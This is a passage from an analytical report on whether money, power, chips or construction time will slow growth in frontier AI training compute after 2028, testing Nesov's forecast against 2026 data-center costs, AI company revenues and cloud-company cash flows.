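Comparing Bernstein's estimate with Foxconn's suggests that a gigawatt costs about a third more with Rubin than with GB200, and that all of the increase comes from the computing equipment. PC Gamer reports an outside estimate of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack, including more than $2 million for memory. At that price, the racks for one gigawatt would cost $28 billion.

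But the two estimates may not include the same items, and SemiAnalysis's total is higher than Foxconn's. Epoch AI, which applies one method to several generations of AI chips, finds that their cost per watt has been almost flat. The cost per gigawatt therefore seems to have changed little up to Blackwell and may be rising with Rubin. A moderate rise would not make computing more expensive if the new chips do enough extra computation per watt to offset it.

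The same report on Bernstein's estimate gives only a partial figure for Google's TPUs, the AI chips Google develops with Broadcom. Broadcom and AMD have each described a sales opportunity of roughly $15 to 20 billion per gigawatt. If that amount replaced the $22 billion of Nvidia equipment in SemiAnalysis's breakdown and nothing else changed, a gigawatt would cost $43 to 48 billion instead of $50 billion.

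Most of these estimates imply that Nesov's price for Abilene was too low. His figure of $4 million per rack is about a third below Bernstein's $5.9 million. By November 2026 the site had about 824 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is enough for roughly 410,000 Blackwell packages, near the low end of his forecast. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the site cost about $31 billion, compared with his estimate of $22 billion to $28 billion.

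A higher price for Abilene also changes how much of the growth in compute comes from spending and how much from price-performance. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 100,000 H100s of 2024 would have cost $4.9 billion. From that system to Abilene, speed rose about 10-fold, spending 6.3-fold and price-performance only 1.6-fold. If spending kept rising 6.3-fold every two years, it would reach about $200 billion in 2028 and $1.25 trillion in 2030, so it would hit its limit sooner than Nesov calculated. However, this calculation assumes that every generation costs the same per watt, so its price-performance figure measures only the gain in energy efficiency.

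### Systems planned for 2027 to 2029

Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes only those where construction has started. Multiplying their power by $38 billion and by Foxconn's $47 billion per gigawatt gives a range for what each would cost:

| Site | IT power | Completion | Cost at $38bn per GW | Cost at $47bn per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | $86bn | $106bn |
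| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | $73bn | $90bn |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | $67bn | $82bn |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | $62bn | $77bn |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | $58bn | $72bn |

The cost of the most expensive announced site on the list would fall between the two extrapolations. It would be 60 to 75 percent of Nesov's $140 billion, but more than the $72 billion that costs would reach in 2028 if they doubled every year from 2024.

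The date within 2028 also matters, because costs that grow 2.35 times a year rise by half in six months. Epoch AI expects Fairwater to be complete in the second quarter. An $86 billion system in mid-2028 would put the trend at about $130 billion by the end of the year. No site on the list would cost that much, but Epoch AI's dashboard gives a build time of about two years for a gigawatt-scale data center, so a developer that started building in late 2026 could still finish one by then.

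Nesov had doubts about his own figure for 2028. In the comments he described the next step as a project of about 5 gigawatts costing $200 billion, of which $140 billion was for computing hardware. He thought 2 gigawatts more likely in 2028, with 5-gigawatt sites arriving between 2029 and 2031. Fairwater's 2.3 gigawatts is close to his 2-gigawatt estimate.

Planned computing capacity falls further short of Nesov's projections than planned cost does. He projected that the 2028 system would perform 1.5e22 FLOP/s in BF16. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, or about 3.7e21 FLOP/s, which is a quarter of what Nesov projected. The largest site in 2026, however, is ahead of his forecast of 1.1e21 FLOP/s at Abilene. That site is Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5e21 FLOP/s.

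These comparisons treat each site as one training system, although companies can split a site among many jobs or link several sites for one run. OpenAI's Stargate program has plans for about 7 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI could assemble a $140 billion system by linking about a third of that capacity.

The estimates for individual sites are also rough. Epoch AI says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time. That uncertainty alone gives Fairwater a cost range of $61 billion to $120 billion. Plans can change too. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

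Nesov's $770 billion training system for 2030 would be far larger than any of these. At $38 to 50 billion per gigawatt, it would take 15 to 20 gigawatts, while Stargate's target for all its sites together is 10. It would cost as much as the largest cloud companies will together invest in data centers, chips and everything else in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

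At Epoch AI's rates, a data center costs about 22 percent of its purchase price each year, so a developer that rented the $140 billion system at cost would pay about $31 billion a year. OpenAI's whole computing bill for 2026, by comparison, is about $50 billion. A 3.5-month training run on the system would cost about $9 billion.

Later systems could also reuse existing buildings and power connections, as Nesov suggests for the 2030s. These make up almost a third of the cost in Epoch AI's breakdown, so a developer replacing only the equipment could buy nearly 1.5 times as much of it for the same money. This would be a one-time gain, possible only after new chips stopped needing very different power and cooling.

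### Earlier forecasts of a stall

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar argument to Nesov's. From 2012, the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser estimated that, at Google's cloud prices, a model on that trend would have cost more than $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Doubling compute per dollar every two years would only delay this last point until May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not done so already.

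The paper was right about the trend. GPT-3 had already fallen short of it in 2020, as the paper noted, and even Grok 3 used about 400 times less compute than the trend predicted for its date.

They thought that progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on larger training runs. Instead, training compute kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. That was slow enough to remain affordable, but it still increased the compute of the largest runs more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 and Grok 3. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion to train a single model. No training run has cost that much yet, but companies have since built systems that cost two to three times that amount.

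Another forecast, made in a 2024 forum post, was based on power and gave a 33 percent chance that growth in the number of GPUs per run would slow sharply right after GPT-5. Its author assumed that GPT-5 would use 250,000 GPUs and that GPT-6 would use 2.5 million, which would need 2.5 gigawatts. The largest data center at the time drew about 150 megawatts, and the author considered the case in which a 2.5-gigawatt site took four years to build. That timing looks about right, since Fairwater should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. The assumptions about the models were far off. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has confirmed only that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs. The author later noted that the claim was probably wrong, because developers can train one model across several data centers.

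A lower forecast has been more accurate so far. Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. For July 2025, their trend gives about $310 million, compared with an estimated $490 million for Grok 4. For September 2026, it gives about $860 million, which is within the range of $500 million to $1.1 billion calculated above for Astra. They also cite a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, but no known run that year came near that amount.

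Lohn and Musser could be confident about their dates because the trend they studied was so steep. If they had overestimated costs by a factor of two, each date would have moved by only 3.4 months. The same error moves a date by about ten months at Nesov's rate of 2.35 times a year, and by a year if costs double annually. Nesov's forecast of when developers can no longer afford the next system is therefore less certain than theirs, and it depends more on how much money developers can raise.

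## Can AI companies finance the next increases?

Anthropic could probably finance a $140 billion training system, the scale Nesov projected for 2028. To finance the $770 billion system he extrapolated for 2030, a developer would need to earn roughly $300 billion to $600 billion a year. Anthropic, which earns more than OpenAI, had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $81 billion in late October 2026.

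### Four sources of money

A developer can pay for a system out of revenue, sell new shares, borrow, or rent from a cloud company that builds the data center at its own expense. Nesov expects these sources of funding to fall short by about 2030 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

Revenue carries the least risk, but it also has to pay for staff, experiments and the computing that serves customers.

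Selling new shares raises money at once but dilutes existing owners. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $107 billion Anthropic raised in total would pay for about three-quarters of the $140 billion system. But $770 billion is seven times what Anthropic raised, and more than 40 percent of the company's market value, which was nearly $1.8 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

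Borrowing is harder when chips are the collateral, because they lose value quickly. Suppose a developer borrows the full price of its chips and repays a fifth of it each year. If chips lose 28 percent of their value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, then after one year the developer still owes 80 percent of the price, while the chips are worth 72 percent. After two years it owes 60 percent and the chips are worth 52 percent. A careful lender therefore wants a deposit or a guarantor. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease for Anthropic of about $36 billion, structured to keep the debt off the company's balance sheet. Augment reported that Broadcom, which makes AI chips, would support the hardware's resale value for the safest classes of lenders, though nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

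A cloud company can usually borrow more cheaply than a developer, and can rent the chips to somebody else if the developer fails. The cash its other businesses produce limits how much it can finance.

Shareholders, lenders and cloud companies put up money because they expect AI revenue later. Their money can bring spending forward by some years but cannot replace revenue permanently.

Investors also rarely commit the whole sum in advance. Epoch AI argues that they will pay for one increase in computing and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next, because returns are so uncertain. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

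Because funding comes in steps, Nesov's series is harder to finance than its yearly costs suggest. A very large data center takes about two years to build, so investors would have to commit to the $770 billion system in 2028. The $140 billion system would only just be running by then, and its first model would not have earned anything yet, so the main evidence on returns would come from the much cheaper systems of 2026. Epoch AI concedes that investors might not need to wait for returns if benchmarks or scaling laws could predict economic value. Rapid revenue growth from existing models could also persuade them to invest.

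### The revenue test

In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader asked what revenue would justify this investment. Nesov estimated from the existing technology giants that a company can earn about $100 billion a year from a product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world. He thought the winning AI companies might stay near that level for a while if AI did not get much better. If AI did get much better, he thought the market would be some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. The reader replied that any such estimate is speculative and that investors will go by the revenue they can already see.

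The latest revenue figures are much better documented for Anthropic than for OpenAI:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6bn | $10.9bn |
| Run rate | $81bn (end of October) | about $50bn (end of November) |
| Basis | company filings | mostly unnamed sources |

Anthropic reported its quarterly results to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and Mint also took the run rate from the company's filings. The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from a person familiar with a call to investors on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the same figure to Greg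 Brockman, OpenAI's president, speaking at a public event. The Information quoted a single unnamed source for OpenAI's operating loss, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeated the figure.

The two companies also count revenue differently. According to CAIA's *Chronicles of an Allocator*, a meaningful part of it comes through cloud resellers and is recorded gross, which means that a developer counts the full price even though the reseller keeps a share. Blake reports that the figure being cited for OpenAI's revenue run rate fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

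A simple way to test what a company can afford is to spread the purchase price over five years. The $140 billion system then costs $28 billion a year and the $770 billion system costs $154 billion a year, before power, staff and interest. At Epoch AI's all-in yearly rate, the larger system would cost about $172 billion a year.

The test also needs the share of revenue that a developer can spend on one system. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That spending covered customer use, experiments and training, so one system could take the whole 55 percent only if it did all three. The table also shows the result for an assumed share of 25 percent, which leaves money for other data centers.

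| | $140bn system | $770bn system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year over five years | $28bn | $154bn |
| As a share of Anthropic's run rate | 35% | 190% |
| As a share of OpenAI's run rate | 56% | 308% |
| Revenue needed if it takes 55% | $51bn | $280bn |
| Revenue needed if it takes 25% | $112bn | $616bn |

Anthropic comfortably passes the easier test for the $140 billion system. It added $10 billion to its revenue run rate in October, and at that pace it would pass the stricter test early in 2027, well before the system is due. OpenAI's revenue is just short of what the easier test requires, and its losses already exceed its revenue.

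To support the $770 billion system, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to between 3.5 and 7.6 times its current level by late 2030, or by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year. Its recent growth has been far faster, with revenue in the first nine months of 2026 about 13 times that of a year earlier. But the upper figure would make Anthropic one of the world's few largest companies by revenue. If the world's wages total $50 trillion a year, a round number within Nesov's range, the revenue needed is 0.6 to 1.2 percent of them. AI would not have to replace most human labor to pay for such a system, but one developer would have to earn much more than Nesov's $100 billion.

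He thought a single AI company could plausibly keep building a $200 billion project every two years in the long run. That is $100 billion a year, which would require about $180 billion in annual revenue at Anthropic's ratio of computing costs to revenue, unless a richer partner pays part of the bill.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If the cost of the $140 billion system is spread over three years instead of five, it rises to $47 billion a year, and over six years it falls to $23 billion. Cloud companies' yearly profits also change by tens of billions of dollars depending on whether they spread the cost of chips over four years or six, according to youngju.dev (2026).

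### How much the cloud companies can carry

In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would soon exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash flow by 23 percent, which would put the crossover in the third quarter. Epoch AI warned that it could come anywhere from the second quarter to the fourth, depending on the starting point used for the trend.

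The forecast was about right. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Spending had doubled in a year, while cash flow had risen 29 percent. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left over. Before 2026, they had not spent more than their cash flow since 2011.

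The strain differs a good deal between companies. Free cash flow in the table is operating cash flow minus capital spending:

| | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |

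The plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Most of the quarterly figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results, and from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had positive free cash flow of $36.4 billion.

The companies can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because they pay for a data center at once but charge it against profits over several years. Epoch AI found that all five are profitable, and increasingly so. Their cloud businesses are also growing quickly. Google Cloud grew fastest (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and 王 reports increases of 48 percent for Microsoft's Azure and 39 percent for Amazon's AWS.

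To cover the gap, the companies have cut payments to shareholders and sought money from outside investors. The five reduced share buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion, and SpaceX signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

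The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects this to continue. According to 王, it forecasts that six companies, the five above plus SpaceX, will as a group have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover only by 2029. It is also watching for excess capacity and for contracts that work like debt but don't appear as debt.

At the pace of the first nine months, the five cloud companies' operating cash flow would total about $724 billion in 2026. As a rough projection, if that grows by 23 to 29 percent a year, the average company would generate about $400 billion to $430 billion over 2027 and 2028 combined. The $140 billion system would use about a third of that. Over 2029 and 2030, the average company would generate $600 billion to $710 billion, less than the cost of the $770 billion system. A cloud company could build that system only if it borrowed heavily or were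 much richer than average.

Some companies may be willing to spend far beyond their cash flow. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus data centers in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026. The 2027 figure is almost twice the price of Nesov's 2028 system. But it is only a plan, and some of the capacity would serve outside customers rather than xAI.

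Developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, so total spending has not had to rise as fast as their own. Epoch AI says the leading developers still use only part of the world's AI computing, but may use a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total production. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production further would require dramatic economic changes, since AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

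### Has AI already met the condition of commercial success?

Revenue has grown much faster than Nesov's anchor suggested. When he wrote in 2025, Anthropic was heading for $1.16 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Sixteen months after that half-year ended, Anthropic's run rate was close to $100 billion, the level at which Nesov thought the winners might settle. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate had already passed that level.

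Anthropic also has a large cash reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, after a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The listing would bring the reserve to roughly $235 billion, before fees and later spending. Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year did not reduce this reserve, because $94 billion of it was an accounting charge on financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of that charge arose because notes convertible into Anthropic shares rose in value as the company did.

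In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. An older, more cautious estimate supports the same conclusion when compared with current revenue. One respondent in *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a discussion thread about a possible funding collapse, suggested that an AI company might afford about 5 gigawatts in total even without significant capability gains. At Epoch AI's rates, 5 gigawatts cost about $43 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, so it is already almost at that level.

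However, according to the same answer, the existing trend called for a single 5-gigawatt training system by 2028, on top of everything else a company runs. Anthropic's current revenue is enough for the total, but not for a training system of that size within it.

Growth is also less certain than the yearly figures suggest. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent from the first quarter to the second, but by 47 percent from the second to the third. Even at that slower rate, revenue would grow 4.6 times in a year, and it grew at the same pace in October. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

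Profits are further off. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and returned to a loss in the third. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint. If they are right, even the more successful of the two companies would depend on reserves and outside money in the years when Nesov's largest systems are due.

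AI has therefore succeeded enough commercially for the 2028 system, at least for Anthropic, but not for the 2030 system. Nesov's two anchors were far apart, at $100 billion and tens of trillions of dollars, and the revenue needed to continue the trend to 2030 is near the bottom of that range.

### Commitments and circular financing

Anthropic's commitments have grown along with its revenue. It has agreed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable. That is 11 times its run rate and more than the price of Nesov's 2030 system. But the payments extend to 2045 and cover customer use as well as training.

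The payments due within a year are a better guide to the financial strain. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. To keep spending on computing at its third-quarter share of about 58 percent of revenue, it would need at least $122 billion of revenue in those 12 months. If revenue were $81 billion, these commitments alone would take 87 percent of it. Anthropic is therefore counting on rapid growth, though its cash reserve would cover a year or two of disappointing growth.

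Some of the commitments in the total could shrink or end early. According to The Indian Express, The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion, some of which depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their $15 billion-a-year contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. Such clauses shift the risk of falling demand from Anthropic to the data center's owner, who still has to pay for the facility.

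OpenAI has less room to increase its spending. It plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which equals its annualized revenue. An operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter comes to about $44 billion a year, although not every operating cost is paid in cash. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its stock market listing until 2027. The first $11 billion of the new round would cover one quarter's operating loss. People inside the company had already worried that it might struggle to pay for its computing if growth slowed, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by MacroMicro.

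Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, adds a further risk. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7 percent. Both companies, like Microsoft, also sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also backing Meta's share sale, according to Finance.ua. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, was its largest supplier in 2025. Microsoft accounted for close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

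These arrangements are not fraudulent, and they can make sense for both sides, since a chipmaker knows more than most investors about how its chips are selling. But they make demand harder to judge. Microsoft, for example, has $677 billion of commercial orders still to fulfil, and part of that is probably from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside investors to pay for it. A fall in one company's value would also weaken the others. Amazon helps finance Anthropic's computing and held a stake in the company worth about $159 billion at the listing price, so a collapse in Anthropic's shares would hurt Amazon too.

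Suppliers' investments are still small compared with what customers pay. The private share sale raised a one-time $26 billion, while Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter. The quality of some of that revenue is uncertain, because other developers buy output from Anthropic's models to train their own. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice, called distillation. The company has not disclosed how much revenue distillation brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

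### The telecom boom

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. When they could no longer raise enough money after 2000, many went bankrupt. The internet kept growing, and other companies later used the cables.

Nesov uses telecom investment around 2000 to estimate how far the largest investments can grow over decades. The biggest telecom projects of that time, by companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $10 to 14 billion, or $19 to 26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. He assumes a similar increase after an AI crash, from $140 billion a year to $420 billion by 2050. A training system that took two years of that spending would cost $840 billion. On this assumption, the second 2,000-fold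 increase in compute would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

His comparison is out of date. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, roughly 8 to 12 times as much as the largest telecom projects. With that figure, the increase since 2000 averages about 9 percent a year instead of 5. But this compares the peak of one boom with what may be the peak of another, so it may overstate the long-run trend.

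AI spending differs from the telecom boom in several ways, according to Longterm Wiki. Five or six companies do most of the spending, whereas dozens of carriers built the telecom networks. The large cloud companies also have strong balance sheets, while many telecom firms were new and deep in debt. A cloud company that overbuilds can therefore survive large losses, although this protection has weakened since capital spending overtook cash flow.

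An AI bust would be worse than the telecom bust in one respect, because AI chips last only three to five years, compared with 15 to 20 for telecom equipment. Buyers of a bankrupt telecom company's cables had many years to find a use for them, but chips from a failed data center would soon be obsolete. The data center's buildings and power connections would keep more of their value. For a short time after a crash, surviving developers could buy or rent chips cheaply, so the compute used in the largest training run might not fall as far as spending.

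A later crash would probably do more damage than an early one because AI companies would have more debt. According to the discussion thread on a funding collapse, a company at the 5-gigawatt level could rely on a technology giant's support, but continuing the trend beyond that level would take much more borrowing. Nesov expected a slowdown in 2029 or 2030 to bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant, with Google a possible exception.

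### Signs that finance has become the limit

A company may spend less than planned because it is short of money or because it cannot get what it ordered. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies delivered capacity late, so construction delays limited its spending. Anthropic's third-quarter loss also points to a shortage of computing. The company attributed the loss largely to $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year contracts, and a developer short of money would not pay extra to get chips sooner.

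If financing became the limit, developers would give up reserved capacity while chips and powered sites were still available. Chip rental prices would fall, and contracts such as Anthropic's with SpaceX would end early. Nobody would start building a much larger system, even if the power and equipment were available. Construction of Nesov's 2030 system, on a scale of 15 to 20 gigawatts, would have to start by about 2028.

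Fundraising terms should change earlier. In 2026 investors were still eager for some of the largest offers. Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale drew $85 billion of orders, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range. But Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent after its October results, their largest one-day fall since it went public, and rising bond yields made borrowing more expensive. A failed bond sale by a large cloud company, or share sales that succeed only when chipmakers buy much of the issue, would be a stronger sign that money is getting harder to raise.

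OpenAI is the first company to watch because it has larger losses and less revenue. If its run rate stays near $50 billion and it cannot complete its funding round or its 2027 listing, it will have to cut its computing plans, even if enough power and chips are available.

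## Will power, chips or construction time slow growth before money does?

Shortages of parts already limit the world's supply of AI computing, and construction schedules suggest that the largest sites will grow more slowly from 2027. Both effects come before 2030, when Nesov expects money to run short, but they point to a milder slowdown, with growth of 2 to 2.5 times a year rather than the 1.4 times he expects once spending stops rising.

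### Electricity

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $525 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Such a data center costs about $50 billion to build at the higher estimates, so a year's electricity comes to about 1 percent of that. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI lists at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, would use at most $580 million of electricity a year at that price, or 1.7 percent of its cost. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt data center would rise by only about 6 percent.

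A late power connection costs far more than expensive electricity. The computing equipment for one gigawatt costs about $34 billion in SemiAnalysis's breakdown. If it loses 28 percent of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed for chips, equipment waiting for power loses about $800 million a month. That is more than a doubled electricity price would add in a year. A developer with chips on hand should accept almost any realistic price for power that arrives sooner, for instance from gas turbines at the site. A developer that can postpone delivery of the chips avoids the loss in value but still goes without the computing.

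The United States as a whole has enough electricity for the next few years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of US generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but 25 percent of Japan's, half of France's and 90 percent of the UK's. The harder problem is finding a single site that can get a gigawatt or two on time. The largest US power plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI assumes two to three years for AI projects because strong demand may remove some of the usual delays.

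So far, power has not stopped the largest sites from growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.4, which matches the 40 percent annual improvement in chips' energy efficiency given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

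If sites could not get any more power, their computing capacity would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the same rate that Nesov expects if spending stops rising. The two rates match, according to the same overview, because computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so each dollar spent on AI chips has bought hardware that draws roughly the same number of watts.

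Industry views of the power supply in 2028 conflict. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that chip suppliers expect stricter US policy on data centers after the November 2026 midterm elections. It thinks this policy and limits on power could together change how much companies build in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, was more confident in October. It had sent teams to the US to inspect data center construction and power supply. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the cloud companies were ready, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). TSMC has reason to check, since it plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*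 (2026). But its customers want it to make more chips, which gives them an incentive to sound ready.

### Growth in the supply of AI chips

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew by a factor of about 6 per year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of 2.5 per year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but notes that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

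Total supply has therefore grown more slowly than the largest training systems, which have grown about 3.5-fold a year by Nesov's count. At these rates, the largest system's share of the world's chips has to grow about 1.4-fold each year.

That share is still small. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI gave as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra are half a percent of that number, and the 410,000 or so at Abilene are 2 percent. Their shares of computing power are larger, because Blackwell GPUs are faster than the average chip in the total. Even so, one system could grow for several years before total supply alone stopped it. Scarcity affects a developer mainly because rivals and its own customers compete for the same chips.

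### Wafers, packaging and memory

A leading AI chip has three parts that are hard to make in larger numbers. Logic dies do the calculations, and TSMC makes them on silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stores data and feeds it to the logic dies at high speed. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

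Epoch AI estimated how much of each the four largest US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025:

| Part | Main suppliers | Share of world supply used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, about 90 percent | about 12 percent |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90 percent |

The shares depend on estimates of chip sales, wafer prices and the fraction of usable chips per wafer, none of which the companies publish in full. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the packaging share lower, at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded. But the logic share is so much smaller that such differences don't matter. In 2025 AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They already bought nearly all the packaging and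 memory, so they could get more of those only if suppliers expanded.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then increased its packaging capacity from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoints of the ranges that Epoch AI cites. The shortage has eased, but in July 2026 Wei still called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

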